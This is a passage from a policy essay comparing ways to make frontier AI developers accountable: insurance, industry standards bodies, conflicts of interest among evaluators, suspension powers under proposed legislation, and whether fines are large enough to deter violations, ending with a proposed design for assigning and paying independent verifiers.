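The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Suppose a model has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing $2 billion of insured damage, an average loss of $10 million a year. If the developer convinces its insurer that the chance is only one in 1,000, the insurer might charge $2 million a year and would lose an average of $8 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would lose nothing unless the government found out.

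An insurer's income depends on its verdict, so it is not an independent judge. But its stake encourages accuracy, because it pays too many claims if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. An insurer with $500 million in capital would go bankrupt whether the damage was $1 billion or $20 billion, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference. It might also collect premiums for decades before a rare disaster showed that it had underestimated the risk.

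### Letting competitors judge one another

A body run by the industry could choose verifiers for its members, so that no developer hired its own. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private authority that oversees American brokers. It would vet advanced models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the planned name.

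Modeling an AI body on FINRA leaves open who should fund it, who should oversee it, and who should keep the fines. Brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, so an AI body that copied it closely would have some financial interest in convicting its members. An AI body without a government overseer might have the opposite problem, because the companies that funded it could cut its budget if it became too strict.

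*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested AI companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to do this, but a company that would gain customers from a competitor's delay is a poor judge of whether the delay is necessary. Rivals could also be too lenient. If OpenAI tests Anthropic's model in March and Anthropic tests OpenAI's in June, both may prefer that OpenAI be lenient in March so that Anthropic will return the favor.

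Coordination among competitors may also break antitrust law, which bars them from agreeing to limit competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption to let developers agree on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, because the leading companies could use common rules to keep out newcomers.

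### How independent are the evaluators?

Changing who pays an evaluation organisation does not remove its staff's personal interests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluations. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on a checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

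Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum in two blog posts. In November he argued that its members had close ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who moved between the two. His December post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes gaps in AEF-1. The question about employment covers only the present, so an evaluator could answer "no" after leaving the developer last month or while waiting for a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

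In one case he cites, a person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. In another, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI helped METR evaluate the company, and the checklist did not mention this.

These cases show that the checklist misses conflicts, but not that any of the findings were wrong. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job talks, so METR seems to have volunteered something the checklist did not cover. But readers who learn from a disclosure that an evaluator wanted a job at Anthropic still cannot tell how much that affected the report. American heart associations go further than disclosure when they write medical guidelines, letting a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

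AEF-1 also lets a competitor have financial control over an evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. In November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors, who work inside the developer. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

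An evaluator's dependence on access is harder to fix with disclosure. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, and can strongly influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still soften a report to keep its access.

The FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to give IVOs access. A developer that refused a reasonable request could be fined for each day it refused, and the IVO's report would have to describe any serious limits on its access. The developer could still hire a different IVO next time, and researchers without a licence would depend on invitations, as they do now.

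Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials were wary of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Evaluators who want a slowdown might find faults too readily, while those hoping for a job at a developer might find too few. Testing evaluators on a mix of sound systems and systems with known faults would be a better way to measure both kinds of error than arguing about their motives.

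### What happens after a bad report

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own framework. An outsider would therefore have to give a view on disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, though perhaps only after the model's release. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the company could not soften it first.

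The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. This would remedy much of the silence that the Belfer Center found. But the developer could still refuse to act, because the bill sets fines for failing to answer, not for rejecting a recommendation. The Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

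The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model when a catastrophe is imminent, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary, having made the accusation and decided to suspend the model, would also run the hearing or choose the officer who did. No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

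Anthropic's draft separates these jobs better. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, points out that the draft contains no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The verdict may therefore be biased even though the judge is independent.

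Anthropic has its own reasons to fear a powerful Secretary. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the shutdown power if they expected a president to abuse it. Anthropic may sincerely believe this, but the view also suits its business, and it is impossible to tell from the draft alone whether belief or business interest mattered more.

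A compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately, but only for two weeks, after which a judge would decide the case afresh. This would allow a quick response to emergencies while limiting the damage from a false accusation.

After a bad report, the White House accord requires only that the board committee ensure the company fixes the problem. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and no way to enforce it.

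### Fines large enough to deter

The European Union's AI Act sets the largest of the fines compared here. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the attorney general has to sue, so a court decides whether the developer pays. The FRONTIER Act would also send cases to court. Its ordinary limit is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation. The limit rises to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

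To test these figures against the deterrence condition, suppose a developer with a turnover of $30 billion has finished a model but needs 30 days to install a safeguard that the law requires. Each day of delay would cost it $5 million in profit, so it gains $150 million by releasing the model immediately and adding the safeguard later. Suppose also that the authorities have a one-in-four chance of finding and proving the violation, and that they always get the maximum fine when they do. To deter the developer, that fine must exceed $600 million ($150 million divided by 0.25).

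| Law or bill | Maximum fine for this violation | Average fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $225 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 |
| California | $1 million | $250,000 |

Only the European fine is large enough, and only if the Commission imposes at least two-thirds of the maximum. At half the maximum, the average fine would be $112.5 million and the early release would still be profitable.

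Better detection would not make the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine an effective deterrent, because the developer gains $5 million a day and can lose at most $1 million a day. It would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The fine for disobeying an emergency order is $10 million a day, so the expected fine exceeds the gain if the chance of a penalty is above one half, which seems likely when the government has just ordered the company to stop. Anyone who wilfully disobeys could also go to prison for up to ten years.

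Besides fines, court orders to comply and the risk of losing customers can deter a developer from breaking a safety law. If a public verdict cost this developer $600 million in lost business, even California's law would deter it. The smaller fines may also be enough to deter violations that save a company little, such as filing a report late.

A harm-based penalty could be far smaller or far larger than these. If releasing the model without the safeguard creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 million and the harm-based fine is $4 million. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fine is $4 billion. Nobody can estimate such risks reliably, but a developer's sales forecasts show roughly what it expects to gain from an early release. A court could therefore apply the deterrence condition with more confidence than a harm-based penalty.

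The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is just as uncertain, because both the benefits and the risk are open to interpretation. That leaves room for self-serving bias, though clearer rules from the Commerce Department would leave less.

The bill also has no rule on where the fines go. Federal penalties normally go to the Treasury, so the official who brings the case gets no direct reward. But state attorneys general could also sue, and if a state let its attorney general's office keep a share of the fines, the office would have a financial reason to do so. Research on profit-seeking punishment suggests that developers might then see its penalties as weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

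### A design that separates the parts

Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's licences and access rights but change who controls each decision. Suppose the law covers five developers, each with a turnover of $30 billion, and a full assessment costs $10 million a year.

A public office would assign each developer an IVO chosen at random from those with a licence and no conflict of interest. The IVO would stay for three years to give it time to learn how the company works. The developer could object to the choice only by showing a conflict that the office had missed. A strict report would then not affect the IVO's chance of getting more work.

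Each developer would pay 0.04% of its turnover, or $12 million a year, into a common fund. The fund would pay the IVO a flat $9 million, plus $1 million if its findings proved accurate. The remaining $2 million would pay a second IVO to repeat a random fifth of the work, using the same evidence but without seeing the first IVO's conclusions. If the two disagreed, outside experts would examine the evidence rather than assume the second IVO was right.

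The office could also test the IVO by planting faults. With help from a few of the developer's security staff, it might switch off a monitor on an isolated copy of a system, record this in a sealed note, and see whether the IVO reported it. Those staff could warn the IVO, so these tests would work best alongside the repeated assessments.

The IVO would report what it found but would not decide the penalty. A panel of judges on fixed salaries would hear the government and the developer, give a verdict and set the fine. They would start from the developer's gain divided by the chance of detection, and the fine could not exceed 3% of turnover.

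In the early-release example, this gives $600 million if the judges make no mistakes. If they acquit 10% of guilty developers and convict 5% of innocent ones, the deterrence condition requires about $706 million ($150 million divided by 0.25 × 0.85). That is below the $900 million maximum, which would be too low if the two error rates added up to a third or more.

The fines would go to a fund for people and organisations harmed by AI systems, such as a company that a model had broken into. The public office, the IVOs and the judges would receive nothing from the fund, and the fund's managers would have no say in choosing them.

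The weakest point of this design is that few people can do the work. Gujarat could call on engineering colleges outside the audit business. For advanced AI, the second IVO would probably recruit from the same few companies and research groups as the first, and staff at both might hope to work for the developer one day.

Suppose each IVO misses 20% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, a second IVO repeating the assessment catches 80% of what the first missed. But if both miss the same violations because they share the same training and career hopes, the second assessment catches none of them, and both IVOs still receive their accuracy bonuses.

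Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would help but would make recruitment harder. An evaluator who earns $300,000 and could earn four times as much at a developer gives up $900,000 for every year the rule stops them from working there. The fund could raise salaries, and government institutes or universities could do some of the repeated assessments. Training enough people who have never worked for a developer, and do not expect to, would probably take years.
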